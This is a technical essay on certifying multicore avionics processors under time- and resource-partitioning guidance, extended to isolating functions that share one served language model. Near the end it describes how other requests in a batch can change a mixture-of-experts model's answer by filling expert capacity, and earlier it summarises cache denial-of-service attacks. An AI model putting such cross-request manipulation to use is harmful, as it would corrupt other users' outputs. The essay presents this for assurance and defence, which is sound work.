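Robust time partitioning means that the developer has mitigated time interference between partitions on different cores and that, as a result, no partition uses more than its allocated execution time on the core or cores where it runs. This must hold regardless of what the other cores are doing.

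The two agencies word the last part differently. The FAA mentions only the cases in which partitions run on none or all of the other active cores. GE Aviation asked EASA to include the cases in between, and the European text now reads "one, more than one, or all". A test with every core busy might miss the worst case. For example, the log could slow the landing function most when the text-message core is idle, because a busy text-message core would slow the log too.

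Rapita Systems raised a more basic objection during the consultation. A partition can stay within its allocation and still fail to finish its work, because a timer stops it when its time runs out. Rapita wanted the definition of robust time partitioning to require that each partition meet its critical deadlines. EASA refused, replying that the definition concerns the amount of time an application has available to execute, not a slot in a schedule, and was unlikely to mislead anyone. A separate objective in the guidance does address Rapita's concern by requiring that all the software have enough time to finish. But someone who read only the definition could think a strict timer was enough.

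The definition is also weaker than the Alternative Gold Standard of the 1990s, which ruled out any unintended effect from other partitions. On a multicore processor, the log may delay the landing function as long as the landing function stays within its allocated execution time. Rapita Systems wrote in the title of a 2022 article that robust partitioning "doesn't mean freedom from interference". Regulators thus accepted some interference, provided the applicant knows its source and limits its effect.

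### The objectives

The guidance has ten numbered objectives. An applicant may leave out an objective that does not apply, for example because the processor lacks the relevant mechanism, but must explain why.

The applicant begins with a plan that identifies the exact processor, the number of active cores, the software that will run on them, and the tools for developing and checking that software. The plan must also state whether the platform will provide robust partitioning and how the software uses the cores. Each core may have its own operating system and a fixed set of tasks, or one operating system may control them all. A second planning objective covers how the applicant will divide the shared resources, how it will check the division, and which hardware features can change the processor's behavior as it runs. For example, many chips save energy by slowing a core down, which might delay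 a landing command.

The applicant then chooses and documents the configuration settings, such as which cores are active, how fast they run and how they divide the cache. The processor takes these settings from the voltages on certain pins or from registers that the software writes at startup. If radiation flips a bit in one of those registers during flight, the timing evidence may no longer apply. CAST-32A had its own objective for protecting critical settings. The current guidance keeps the objective's number but refers to the hardware guidance, AMC 20-152A or AC 20-152A, where the requirement applies only at Levels A and B.

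Two objectives deal with interference and capacity. For interference, the applicant identifies the channels through which programs could affect each other, then chooses and verifies a mitigation for each. A channel that cannot affect the software in the final configuration needs no mitigation, and the applicant decides whether to mitigate one whose effect is very small. Channels discovered late in the project need the same treatment. For capacity, the applicant allocates the processor's resources to the applications and verifies that their combined demand does not exceed the supply even in the worst case.

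Software verification has to show that every program works correctly and finishes on time when all the hosted software is running. It also has to cover data and control coupling, the ways one component passes data to another or influences when it runs. Existing guidance considered such links only between components on one core. If an air-data program on one core is writing a new airspeed and altitude into shared memory just as the landing function reads them on another, the landing function might receive the new airspeed with the old altitude. Tests must exercise these connections, including any mechanism that controls access to shared memory.

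The remaining objectives concern failures within the processor and a final summary of how the applicant met the guidance. The table lists all ten. Which column applies depends on the highest level of any application or of the processor itself.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Level A or B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | Identifies the processor, cores, software and tools | Yes | Yes |
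| Planning 2 | Plans the use of shared resources | Yes | Yes |
| Resource usage 1 | Chooses and documents the configuration settings | Yes | Yes |
| Resource usage 2 | Protects critical settings | Through the hardware guidance | No |
| Resource usage 3 | Identifies interference channels and verifies their mitigation | Yes | Optional if nothing requires robust partitioning |
| Resource usage 4 | Allocates resources and verifies that demand does not exceed supply | Yes | No |
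| Software 1 | Verifies that all software works and finishes on time | Yes | Yes |
| Software 2 | Tests data and control coupling, including between cores | Yes | Yes |
| Error handling 1 | Detects and contains failures within the processor | Yes | No |
| Accomplishment summary 1 | Documents how it met the objectives | Yes | Yes |

Rapita Systems also asked EASA to mark the objectives that someone other than the developer should check, as DO-178C does. EASA replied that it had marked four objectives in its table, but the published table has no such marks. Instead, a note in the European text requires the plans to show how the applicant will apply this independence wherever the software or hardware guidance calls for it.

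### Separate verification in return for robust partitioning

An applicant who has verified both robust resource partitioning and robust time partitioning may verify each application and determine its worst-case execution time (WCET) without all the other software running on the other cores at the same time. The supplier of the text-message function can then finish its tests before the landing function exists, as it could on a partitioned single-core processor.

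On any other platform, an applicant may do this only for a component, or a set of requirements, whose interference it has mitigated or ruled out by design. It must test everything else on the actual processor, with all the software running in the final configuration. In that case, the applicant should determine the worst-case execution time by analysis and confirm it with a test under the same conditions. The European aircraft-equipment maker Safran objected that such analysis was not yet practical for multicore processors. EASA answered that the test on the complete system would still be necessary.

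GE Aviation doubted that even robust partitioning justified separate tests. Manufacturers keep the internal mechanisms of their processors proprietary, so GE asked whether applicants should measure the complete system in every case. EASA compared separate testing to what it already allowed on single-core platforms, where applicants have also shown that they sufficiently mitigated interference. It added that applicants must still be able to show that every program has enough time when all of them run together. EASA did not specify how an applicant with only separate test results should show this. The applicant has to use the evidence for robust partitioning to extend those results to the complete system, so an undiscovered interference channel could invalidate the timing results of several applications.

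Applicants can also lose the benefit when they modify the system. The UK's civil aviation authority wanted a note saying that any modification would require new evidence that the partitioning still works. EASA left the note out because, in its view, anyone who claims credit for robust partitioning already has to show that it survives each change.

If nothing on the processor is above Level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis. The applicant can then no longer verify each application separately and has to test the software with everything running. This may suit a small unit from a single supplier, but it would be awkward for a platform on which ten companies deliver software at different times.

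### A 4 ms task in a 6 ms slot

Suppose the landing function has a task that takes at most 4 milliseconds (ms) when the other cores are idle, and its slot in the schedule is 6 ms long. When the text-message function and the log both use memory heavily, the task runs at half speed and can take up to 8 ms, which is longer than its slot.

At 6 ms, the timer interrupts the task with about three-quarters of its work done, and the function sends no new command. The schedule has worked correctly, and no other partition has lost any time. The task could have tolerated a slowdown of up to 1.5 times, since 1.5 × 4 ms = 6 ms. The engineers have several ways to deal with the problem:

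- They can lengthen the slot to 8 ms, which takes 2 ms from other work on that core and leaves no margin. The result is also unsafe if different software on the other cores could cause an even greater slowdown.
- They can keep the other two cores idle during the slot. The task then takes 4 ms again, but the module gives up most of its extra computing power for that time.
- They can limit how often the other cores may access memory. If the limit keeps the slowdown to 1.4 times, the task takes at most 5.6 ms and fits.

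Now suppose they choose the limit and verify it against the heaviest memory use it permits, with any combination of the other cores active. The landing function's supplier can then measure 4 ms on an otherwise idle processor, multiply by 1.4 and rely on the result of 5.6 ms. A new version of the log cannot change that result, because the limit applies to any software on the log's core.

Without such a limit, the engineers might test the complete module and find that the task takes 5.5 ms, because the current log uses memory only moderately, and the module passes. A year later, the airline installs a log that searches old records more often, and the task takes 6.3 ms. Testing the new log by itself would not reveal the problem. The engineers therefore have to repeat the timing test of the Level A function because someone changed a Level D one. Partitioning was meant to remove this kind of dependence.

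### Features that the guidance leaves out

The guidance assumes that each application stays on the core where the system placed it at startup. It does not cover platforms on which an operating system or hypervisor can move applications or tasks to another core during operation. Such movement would change which programs run at the same time, so a timing test of one arrangement might not apply to another. The guidance requires determinism, which means producing a predictable outcome, repeatably and within a specific time. An applicant may be able to justify a restricted form of movement, such as switching between a few arrangements qualified in advance, perhaps one for cruise and another for landing.

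The guidance also excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs two or more streams of instructions and appears to the software as several virtual cores. The draft explained that industry and the authorities did not yet know enough about the feature to write guidance for it. In the consultation, the FAA recommended deleting this explanation, saying it was unnecessary and people might disagree with it. EASA deleted it and kept only the remark that the issue is not specific to multicore processors. The FAA included the explanation in its own version, published two years later.

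Applicants may still use either excluded feature, but EASA states that the exclusion does not exempt them from the objectives. They must explain in their plans how the processor's behavior will remain predictable, and in practice they must discuss the feature's use with the authority.

### Partitioning software and the safety net

Under both texts, software that provides partitioning should have at least the assurance level of the most critical software it partitions. In the example, Level A therefore applies to both the operating system and any program that limits the log's memory use.

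The rule covers software, but the interconnect and much of the cache control are hardware that a commercial manufacturer designed for other customers. GE Aviation also asked about firmware, the built-in software that may decide which core gets access to memory first. EASA replied that, as under existing guidance, the applicant tests its own software on the processor and shows that it works correctly with the firmware. The landing function therefore relies on some mechanisms whose developers did not follow Level A procedures.

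This is one reason for a safety net, a set of protections outside the part that might fail. CAST-32A took its definition from an earlier FAA report based on the assumption that "a microprocessor will misbehave". The current definition covers misbehavior in any part of a system and requires the safety net to be independent of its source. The safety net can include functions that monitor the system, avoid faults and restore normal operation.

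For the invented module, a small separate circuit could check that a landing command arrives every 50 ms and lies within safe limits. If a command were late or outside those limits, the circuit would disconnect the module and hand control to a backup computer, whether the cause was a full cache, a firmware error or an interference channel that nobody found. But the circuit can only catch failures that show up in the commands, and it would miss a wrong command that arrived on time and within the limits.

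At Levels A and B, the applicant must identify the effects of failures within the processor and contain them within the equipment. A safety net is one permitted way to do this. An applicant who uses one must still identify interference channels and verify their mitigation, so regulators treat the safety net as a second layer of protection. One commenter complained that the guidance gave too little detail for anyone planning to certify a system with a safety net. EASA said it had removed a fuller explanation that appeared in earlier versions because most of that text repeated FAA research reports.

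### What applicants have to work out

Sharp and colleagues observe that AMC 20-193 deliberately sets out what applicants must achieve but not how. They held workshops to turn each objective into questions an assessor could ask. In their view, an assessment needs specialists in systems, hardware and software together, because no single discipline covers the whole problem. They also report that British defense regulators still regard safety-critical multicore processors as novel, despite the formal guidance.

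EASA left the choice of evidence fairly open. Airbus wanted it to allow simulators that represent the real hardware closely enough. EASA declined to change the text, because a simulator may not reproduce the processor's internal mechanisms and is less likely than the real chip to reveal errors. But it pointed out that the objective requires an applicant to have "verified" the software, not "tested" it, so an authority could accept another method. Whichever method they choose, applicants first have to find the interference channels in a chip whose internal design they may not be able to see.

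## Finding and bounding interference between cores

To bound interference, engineers establish a limit on how much longer a program can take when the other cores are busy. They often express the delay as a slowdown ratio,

Δ = T_interference / T_isolation,

where T_isolation is the program's execution time with the other cores idle and T_interference is its time with them busy. In the example of the 4 ms landing task, the limit on memory use kept Δ to 1.4. A single measurement would not have been a bound, because a later version of the log could push the ratio higher.

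*Assurance of Multicore Processors* (Jean, Mutuel and Soulat, 2020), a report Thales prepared for the FAA, suggests three statements that an applicant should be able to defend. The applicant commits to an interference penalty of x percent under stated restrictions, explains why that figure is trustworthy, and explains why the test method is relevant and feasible. A Δ of 1.4 corresponds to a penalty of 40 percent.

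Mutuel, Jean and colleagues (2017), in *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems*, an earlier report for the FAA, sort interference channels into four groups. For the landing task, which can tolerate a Δ of up to 1.5, a channel would be:

- acceptable if engineers can show that Δ never exceeds 1.4
- unacceptable if they can show a limit, but the limit is 2
- unbounded if they cannot establish any limit
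- faulty if their tests make the processor itself malfunction in a way its manufacturer had not documented.

An unbounded channel may never have caused a long delay in tests. The engineers simply have no good argument that it cannot cause one.

### Measured slowdowns

Mutuel and colleagues measured two programs on the P5040, a four-core Freescale processor that several avionics suppliers favor. A short routine that read consecutive memory locations took about three times as long when the other cores ran a stress program on the same memory controller. A data-fusion program from cockpit software took nearly four times as long. If four programs each slowed down fourfold, running them side by side would be no faster than running them one after another.

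The eight-core P4080, from the same series, did no better. *Hybrid Avionics Integrated Architecture Demonstrator* (Koppenhoefer, 2015), a set of Airbus slides, puts the loss at about a factor of 5 with four cores in use, which outweighed the gain from the extra cores. Agrawal, Fohler and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which a single write to memory took nearly 26 times as long with all eight cores active as with one. Most programs do other work between writes, so a whole program would normally slow down less.

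Academic researchers have written programs that cause much longer delays on cheap single-board computers. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) used a four-core Raspberry Pi 3. The victim program repeatedly read data from the shared cache while attacking programs on the other cores wrote to a large block of memory. The victim took up to 346 times as long as it did when running alone. Attacking programs that only read memory hardly slowed it.

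Bechtel and Yun used a simulator to identify a likely cause of the slowdown. When a cache discards data that a program has changed, the data waits in a small write-back buffer until it is written to main memory. Once that buffer is full, the cache accepts no requests from any core, even for data it already holds. A read that normally takes a few processor cycles can then take hundreds. Giving each core its own part of the cache cut the victim's cache misses from about 20 percent to 0.3 percent, but the victim remained about as slow because the cores still shared the buffer.

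Sullivan, Manley and colleagues studied banks, another shared part of the cache, in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024). Many caches consist of several banks that work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to queue. On a Raspberry Pi 4 with a partitioned cache, the victim took up to 8.7 times as long when the attackers used its bank, and no longer than usual when they used a different one. On the BeagleV Ahead, another four-core board, the victim took up to 3.5 times as long.

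Both victims were artificial programs that depended heavily on the cache. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports results for 32 real-world benchmark programs. The programs took 4.1 times as long on average and 22.5 times as long at worst on a Raspberry Pi 4, and 11 times as long on average and 44.2 times as long at worst on an Odroid-XU4 board.

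Robust partitioning has to hold whatever the other partitions do. No avionics supplier would deliberately install an attacker, but a faulty maintenance logger that writes without pause would behave much like one.

The measured slowdown also depends on the choice of stress program. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports tests on the Xilinx ZU9EG, a chip that combines processor cores with programmable logic. When every program only read memory, the slowdown was a factor of 1.3. It reached 12 with other programs under test and competing programs that also wrote to memory. *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?* (2018) describes software that automatically tunes stress programs for each board. This makes engineers less likely to underestimate the delay, but the software finds only the worst case among those it tries.

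### How PHYLOG searches for channels

Stress programs can only test channels that someone has thought of. PHYLOG, a French project that ran from 2016 to 2020 with funding from the country's civil aviation directorate, developed a more systematic search. Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, describe interference analysis as one of eight activities in the resulting method, which also covers failures, capacity and configuration. For the invented module, engineers would proceed as follows:

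1. They collect what the manuals and their own tests reveal about the processor, and record its settings and which function runs on which core.
2. They model the hardware as three kinds of component. Initiators, such as cores, start requests. Targets, such as main memory or the radio, answer them. Transporters, such as the interconnect, carry requests between the two.
3. They list the transactions, which are the paths that requests can take through the model. The landing function's core reaches main memory through the interconnect, as does the log's core. The text-message function's core uses the interconnect to reach the radio.
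4. Software computes which combinations of transactions could interfere. The landing function and the log meet at both the interconnect and main memory. The landing function and the text-message function meet only at the interconnect, which may be able to carry both requests at once.
5. The engineers write a small stress program for each transaction and run it alone, then alongside the others. If a pair that should be independent slows down, the model is missing something, and they revise it.

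*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert et al., 2026) applied the method to the Raspberry Pi 4. Each of its four cores has a small private cache, and all four share a larger one. As expected, the analysis flagged the shared cache, the bus and main memory. It also flagged the private caches, although no other core can access them directly.

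This happens because the shared cache must hold a copy of everything in the private caches. If the log pushes the landing function's target height out of the shared cache, the landing function's core has to discard its private copy too. An engineer who looked only for parts that several cores use directly would have missed this channel.

The model describes requests, but an applicant needs to know how much a whole program will slow down. Khelassi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Δ for different parts of a program from a record of its instructions. The network's accuracy rose from 42 to 72 percent after they gave more weight to cache use. Programmers can use such estimates to find code to improve, but the estimates are too uncertain to serve as bounds.

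The search also depends on how well engineers build the model. Brau, Jenn and colleagues (2024) note in *A Refinement Method for Interference Analysis* that PHYLOG does not define a clear way to build it. They propose refining the model step by step, and have tried this process on an industrial aerospace system.

### Ways to reduce or limit the delay

Engineers can partition a shared cache in two ways. A cache is like a table, and an item's address determines its row. In cache coloring, the operating system picks memory addresses so that data from different cores falls in different rows. In the other method, the hardware reserves certain columns for each core, which is easier to set up but makes each core's share less efficient. With either method, the log can no longer push the landing function's data out of the cache. But the cores still share the cache's buffers and banks, which is why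 the victims on the Raspberry Pis slowed down despite partitioning. Mutuel and colleagues therefore classify cache partitioning as a way to reduce interference, not to bound it.

A second approach limits how often each core may use memory. A system called MemGuard gives each core a budget of memory accesses per period, typically 1 ms, and tracks them with a counter on the core. When a core uses up its budget, MemGuard pauses its program until the next period. Bechtel and Yun gave each core separate budgets for reading and writing. This let them tightly limit the writes that fill the write-back buffer without slowing ordinary programs much, since those programs depend more on reading.

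These limits can be expensive. Sullivan and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind kept a protected program's Δ to 1.1 at the cost of slowing the restricted programs by up to 300 times. Part of the problem was that a core could still spend its whole budget in one short burst. The researchers instead designed hardware that works over much shorter periods and gives each cache bank its own budget,

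B = (A / P) × S × f,

where A is the number of accesses allowed per period, P is the length of the period in clock cycles, S is the number of bytes per access and f is the clock frequency. With 100 accesses per 1,000 cycles, 64 bytes per access and a clock of 1 GHz, each bank can supply 6.4 gigabytes per second. Restricted programs ran up to 3.66 times as fast as they did with a single budget for the whole cache. The researchers tested the design on a simulated chip, and an avionics supplier could not add it to a processor it had bought.

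Engineers can also schedule competing tasks at different times. To avoid leaving the other cores idle while the landing function runs, they can divide each task into three phases: fetching data into private memory, calculating there, and writing the results back. Only one core at a time can fetch or write, while the others continue calculating. Existing software usually needs rewriting to fit this pattern. Marthy, a prototype for the P5040, avoids the rewriting by controlling memory access from a layer below the application. Mutuel and colleagues report that it added about 30 percent to the execution time of some programs but slowed others by a factor of 10 or more. *A Complete Toolchain for an Interference-Free Deployment of Avionic Applications* (Girbal, Gracia Pérez and colleagues, 2015) describes this trade-off between predictability and performance as an obstacle to using multicore processors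 in safety-critical systems.

Khelassi and colleagues tried a looser form of separation on the Raspberry Pi 4. They measured how much each pair of tasks slowed down when run together, and let the system freeze one task of any pair whose slowdown Δ exceeded a threshold such as 1.5. In their test, a matrix calculation had to finish within 30 ms. It missed about half its deadlines when run alongside a program that wrote heavily to memory, and none when a monitor could freeze that program. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the two tasks ran on the same core. If they did, some of the delay came from ordinary competition for processor time. The monitor also checked only every 50 ms, so in other conditions a deadline could pass before it reacted.

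### A bound from a formula

A memory budget limits how many requests the other cores can make. To bound the delay, engineers also need to know how long each request can hold up the landing function. Pedroni (2026), in *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, derives a limit for one simple kind of processor:

extra time ≤ K × (N − 1) × L.

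Here K is the number of memory accesses that determine the task's execution time, N is the number of cores, and L is the time main memory takes to serve one request. On a three-core processor with L = 100 nanoseconds, a landing task with 5,000 such accesses waits at most 5,000 × 2 × 100 nanoseconds, or 1 ms. If the task takes 4 ms when running alone, it would finish within 5 ms.

The shared cache handles one miss at a time, so each of the other N − 1 cores can have only one request waiting. In the worst case, all of those requests are served first, and each takes L.

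The formula requires a shared cache in which each address has only one possible place, and a main memory with a single bank. Each task must stay on its core and access memory in a fixed order. Pedroni also excludes interrupts, changes in power settings and devices that access memory on their own. The result comes from analysis alone and is meant for custom processors designed to be predictable. It would not apply to the two Raspberry Pis above, because their caches can handle several misses at once.

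Even on a suitable processor, the formula needs two additions. The proof counts one request from each rival core, but a core could send another while the landing task is still waiting. If the hardware always gave the landing task's core the lowest priority, the wait might never end. The bound holds only if each rival core can go ahead of the landing task at most once during each wait, as when the cores take turns. Mutuel and colleagues cite a study that found no limit on waiting time under fixed priorities.

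The formula also covers only the time spent waiting for other cores. If another core has pushed the landing task's data out of the cache, the task needs an extra L to fetch it again. Engineers must either measure the original 4 ms with all 5,000 accesses going to main memory or add as much as 0.5 ms to it.

### Accelerators

Newer chips add accelerators, which are circuits for particular kinds of calculation, such as running neural networks. A second PHYLOG project, from 2021 to 2025, extended the method to them. Lesage and colleagues distinguish four cases by how the accelerator obtains its data:

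- A vector unit built into a core sends its requests through that core, so the model needs no new initiator.
- A passive accelerator only answers requests and counts as a target, much like memory.
- A semi-active accelerator starts work when a core tells it to, but then reads and writes shared memory itself. It counts as an initiator.
- An active accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), operates independently and generates many requests. It is also an initiator, or several.

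GPU manufacturers often do not disclose how their chips assign work to hundreds of cores. If only one application may use the GPU at a time, engineers can treat the whole GPU as one initiator and ignore these details. If several applications run at once, they can interfere with each other inside the GPU. On an Nvidia chip that Lesage and colleagues examined, engineers could confine applications to separate groups of cores, but only by using undocumented features. Using those features conflicts with a requirement to use commercial hardware within its manufacturer's specifications.

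The supporting software for one neural-network accelerator may move calculations back to the main processor when the accelerator cannot perform them. An applicant would then struggle to meet the European guidance's requirement to identify which software runs on each core.

### Arguing that no channel is missing

Even when engineers know every component, they may have too many combinations to test. Mutuel and colleagues count them with a formula. Let s be the number of cores and other initiators with their own memory, d the number of devices that copy data from one target to another, and t the number of targets. Each core can be idle or use one of t targets, which gives 1 + t possibilities. Each copying device can be idle or use one of t² pairs of source and destination. Leaving out the case in which everything is idle, the number of combinations is

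(1 + t)^s × (1 + t²)^d − 1.

| Cores | Copying devices | Targets | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 424 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10,624 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 6,640,624 |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 56,596,340,735 |

Each combination also has many variants, depending on how often the programs access memory and whether they read or write. Jean and colleagues conclude that nobody, including the manufacturer, can test every configuration. Engineers can leave out combinations that the module's settings prevent, and they can use one test to cover several cases, for example when two cores are identical or when a larger combination includes a smaller one. *Identification of multi-core interference* compares this way of counting with PHYLOG and finds that PHYLOG is more compact and still covers all the problematic conflicts.

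Such a comparison only covers components in the model. For a chip with undisclosed parts, Mutuel and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals across the range of possible workloads and looking for sudden jumps in delay. The applicant and the authority agree on the spacing in advance, with closer spacing for more critical equipment. The method assumes that similar workloads cause similar delays, except where the chip changes its mode of operation. They acknowledge that the result is evidence and not a complete demonstration, since a narrow peak in delay could lie between two test points.

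Research on caches shows that an engineer who deals only with the known cause of interference can leave a larger one in place. Earlier researchers had traced slowdowns of up to 21 times to the registers that track cache misses, and believed that simpler processors were less vulnerable. Bechtel and Yun then found the 346-fold slowdown on one of those simpler processors and traced it to a different part.

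Applicants can narrow the search to workloads similar to those of the planned applications. Jean and colleagues suggest this because the penalties from all-out stress tests are often too high to use. But the resulting penalty is valid only for software that uses memory similarly.

Mutuel and colleagues require mitigation for an unbounded channel. The applicant can limit the other cores' access to the shared part or prevent them from using it at the same time. Reducing the interference is not enough, because a smaller delay may still have no known limit. The applicant can also monitor the processor from outside, but Mutuel and colleagues find no single form of monitoring that works well. Monitoring for missed deadlines, for instance, does not easily show whether interference caused them. For a faulty channel, they call for a safety analysis with the manufacturer.

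Engineers can bound interference between cores because a processor has a finite number of shared parts, and they can list most of them from its manuals. The manuals also show how those parts connect, so engineers can work out where requests might meet. Delay is easy to measure, and they can compare it with the landing task's 6 ms slot. To bound interference between functions on a learned model, engineers would need a similar list of what the functions share, some knowledge of how those parts affect each other, and a quantity to measure in place of time.

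## What functions share when one learned model performs them

Suppose one company uses a single model to write press releases, write payroll code and advise the control room of a chemical plant. An interference analysis starts, as it does for a multicore processor, with a list of what these functions share.

The model runs on an accelerator, usually a GPU, whose memory holds the weights. A server program collects the requests and runs them through the model. The server handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes all the tokens of a request and then generates the answer one token at a time. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and the server picks one, often the one with the highest score. The server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

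| Shared resource | What one function could do to another | Whether avionics methods reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time and memory | Delay its answers | Yes, through allocations and deadlines, though current limits rest on estimates |
| Batch | Change how its calculations round, or in some models use up an expert's capacity | Yes, through a fixed order of calculation and enough capacity for every request |
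| Key-value cache | Push out its stored results, or supply wrong ones if the server mixes them up | Yes, through read-only sharing and private areas for writing |
| Context | Change its answer through the text itself | Only if each function gets its own context |
| Weights | Nothing while the weights stay fixed, but both functions inherit the same errors | No |

### Why separate requests are easier to isolate than they look

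All three functions use the same weights, often at the same moment. This does not rule out isolating the functions, because the server only reads the weights. Rushby notes that embedded systems can sometimes keep programs in read-only memory, where faulty software cannot overwrite them. Weights are usually kept in ordinary memory, but the server does not need to write to them after loading them.

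Each new request also gets a fresh context. This resembles the restart model of avionics, in which a program begins every time slot from a fixed point. A long conversation is closer to the restoration model, because the server supplies the earlier text again at each turn. Operators can weaken the separation between functions, for instance by saving notes from one function's requests and adding them to another's.

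In most models, the mathematics also keeps requests in a batch apart, since the formula for one request's output does not contain the others' text. Any influence then comes from how the server and the GPU carry out the calculation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the seed for any random choices, M the model, D the hardware and software, T a set of fixed settings, and B everything about the batch, including the other requests. The server is batch-invariant if y stays the same, to the last bit, for every possible B.

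This equation expresses noninterference in another notation. Deleting the press office's actions from the history corresponds to removing its requests from the batch, and the control room must get the same answer either way. Like the older definition, the equation does not include time. Engineers can test it by running a request alone, running it again in a batch with other requests, and comparing the output bits.

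### How the batch changes an answer

On most servers the bits differ because computers round, and the order of addition can change the rounded total. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each result and splits the work among its cores according to the batch size, so it may add the same numbers in a different order when more requests arrive.

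In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in batch size as the main reason models give varying answers even when the server always picks the highest-scoring token. The batch size varies with the load on the server. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab pointed out that a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets identical bits every time.

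The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the GPU routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Neither birthplace is wrong, but server load can also change the substance of an answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With the server's standard settings, the load changed the text of 790 answers from one model and 484 from the other. It changed the final result in 33 and 16 of those answers, respectively. Each model's accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point, so the load slightly changed which problems the model got wrong but hardly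 changed how many.

A test on a quiet server therefore does not show how the model will answer the control room when the server is busy. The effect is also hard to bound in the way the landing task's slowdown can be bounded, because even a tiny rounding difference can change the next token, and everything after that token may then differ. For this reason, engineers have tried to remove the dependence on server load instead of limiting it.

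### The price of removing it

A fixed order of addition prevents the GPU from using the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's own test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with standard routines, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source server, built a deterministic mode on the batch-invariant routines, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34 percent.

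One function's need for reproducible answers can slow down other functions that gain nothing from reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, so its total output fell by 56 percent. In the same way, the control room's requirement would slow down the press office, which is itself a form of interference.

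Later systems lowered the price by different routes:

- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep most of the fast routines and control the shape of the batch. Their server processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch of fixed size and fills empty places with padding. One generating step took 19.4 ms with standard routines, 88.4 ms with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 ms with CoRun. An avionics engineer would recognize the idea from the fixed schedule, which also leaves a slot empty when its owner has no work.
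- Xin and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines are not enough if the server still chooses among routines according to the batch. Their software draws this choice as a graph and looks for the fewest values to fix so that no path leads from the batch to the choice. For one model's attention routine, a graph of 8,076 values needed only three fixed. After tuning for each workload, the server took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as with standard settings. A tuning made for different traffic could take four times as long as the right one.
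- DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead of the version for generating text negligible.

Rushby's method for proving the separation kernel was to cut every permitted path and then check that no others remained. The graph search does something similar, but only for the choice of routine, so the user still has to supply routines that are batch-invariant.

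Most operators have to switch this protection on themselves. The documentation of vLLM, another popular open-source server, describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature that is off unless the operator enables it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models its developers have validated with the mode, including several mixtures of experts. *LLM-42* reported in January 2026 that operators used deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. For text-to-image models, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reported no known fix that had been evaluated.

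Switching the mode on may not be enough. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) also varied conditions that depend less directly on load, such as whether the server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored results. On a Llama model, three of the four deterministic vLLM and SGLang configurations tested gave identical bits in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four showed differences in every kind of test, including the batch test. vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but none from Gemma 3. The evidence therefore covers one model on one configuration, much as a multicore analysis covers one processor with its settings.

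### When requests compete for an expert

Some mixture-of-experts models lack the mathematical separation between requests. Each of their experts accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, which prevents one popular expert from holding up the rest. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

capacity = k × C × N / n, rounded to a whole number,

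where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts each token uses, and C a margin that the designer chooses. With 96 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and C = 1.6, each expert accepts 38 tokens. If the router sends it a 39th, that token skips the expert or goes to another one.

One request's result can then depend on which experts the other requests need. The researchers showed this in February 2024 with the model Mixtral and the prompt "1+1=". When other requests had filled an expert that the prompt would have used, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. This answer was easy to change, because the model had given 2 a probability of only about 26 percent and 1 about 20 percent. Mixtral also has no limit by default, so the researchers added one, and without it the effect disappeared. The effect also disappeared in their test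 when they raised C to 2 or more, but only a limit as large as the whole batch rules it out.

In avionics terms, this is a shared resource without allocations, because one request could use up an expert's entire capacity. Designers could fix this by either dropping the limit or reserving part of the capacity for each request. Reserving capacity would keep other requests from using that part, but would leave some of it idle.

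### Sharing stored results

If two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, the server can calculate the intermediate results once and use them for both. This saves a lot of computation, but the control room's answer may then depend on results the server calculated for the press office.

The results for a token depend on all the text before it, so the server may reuse them only when that text is exactly the same. Qin and colleagues cite research on servers that relax this rule and reuse a passage's stored results after different text. Those results then carry traces of the first request's context into the second.

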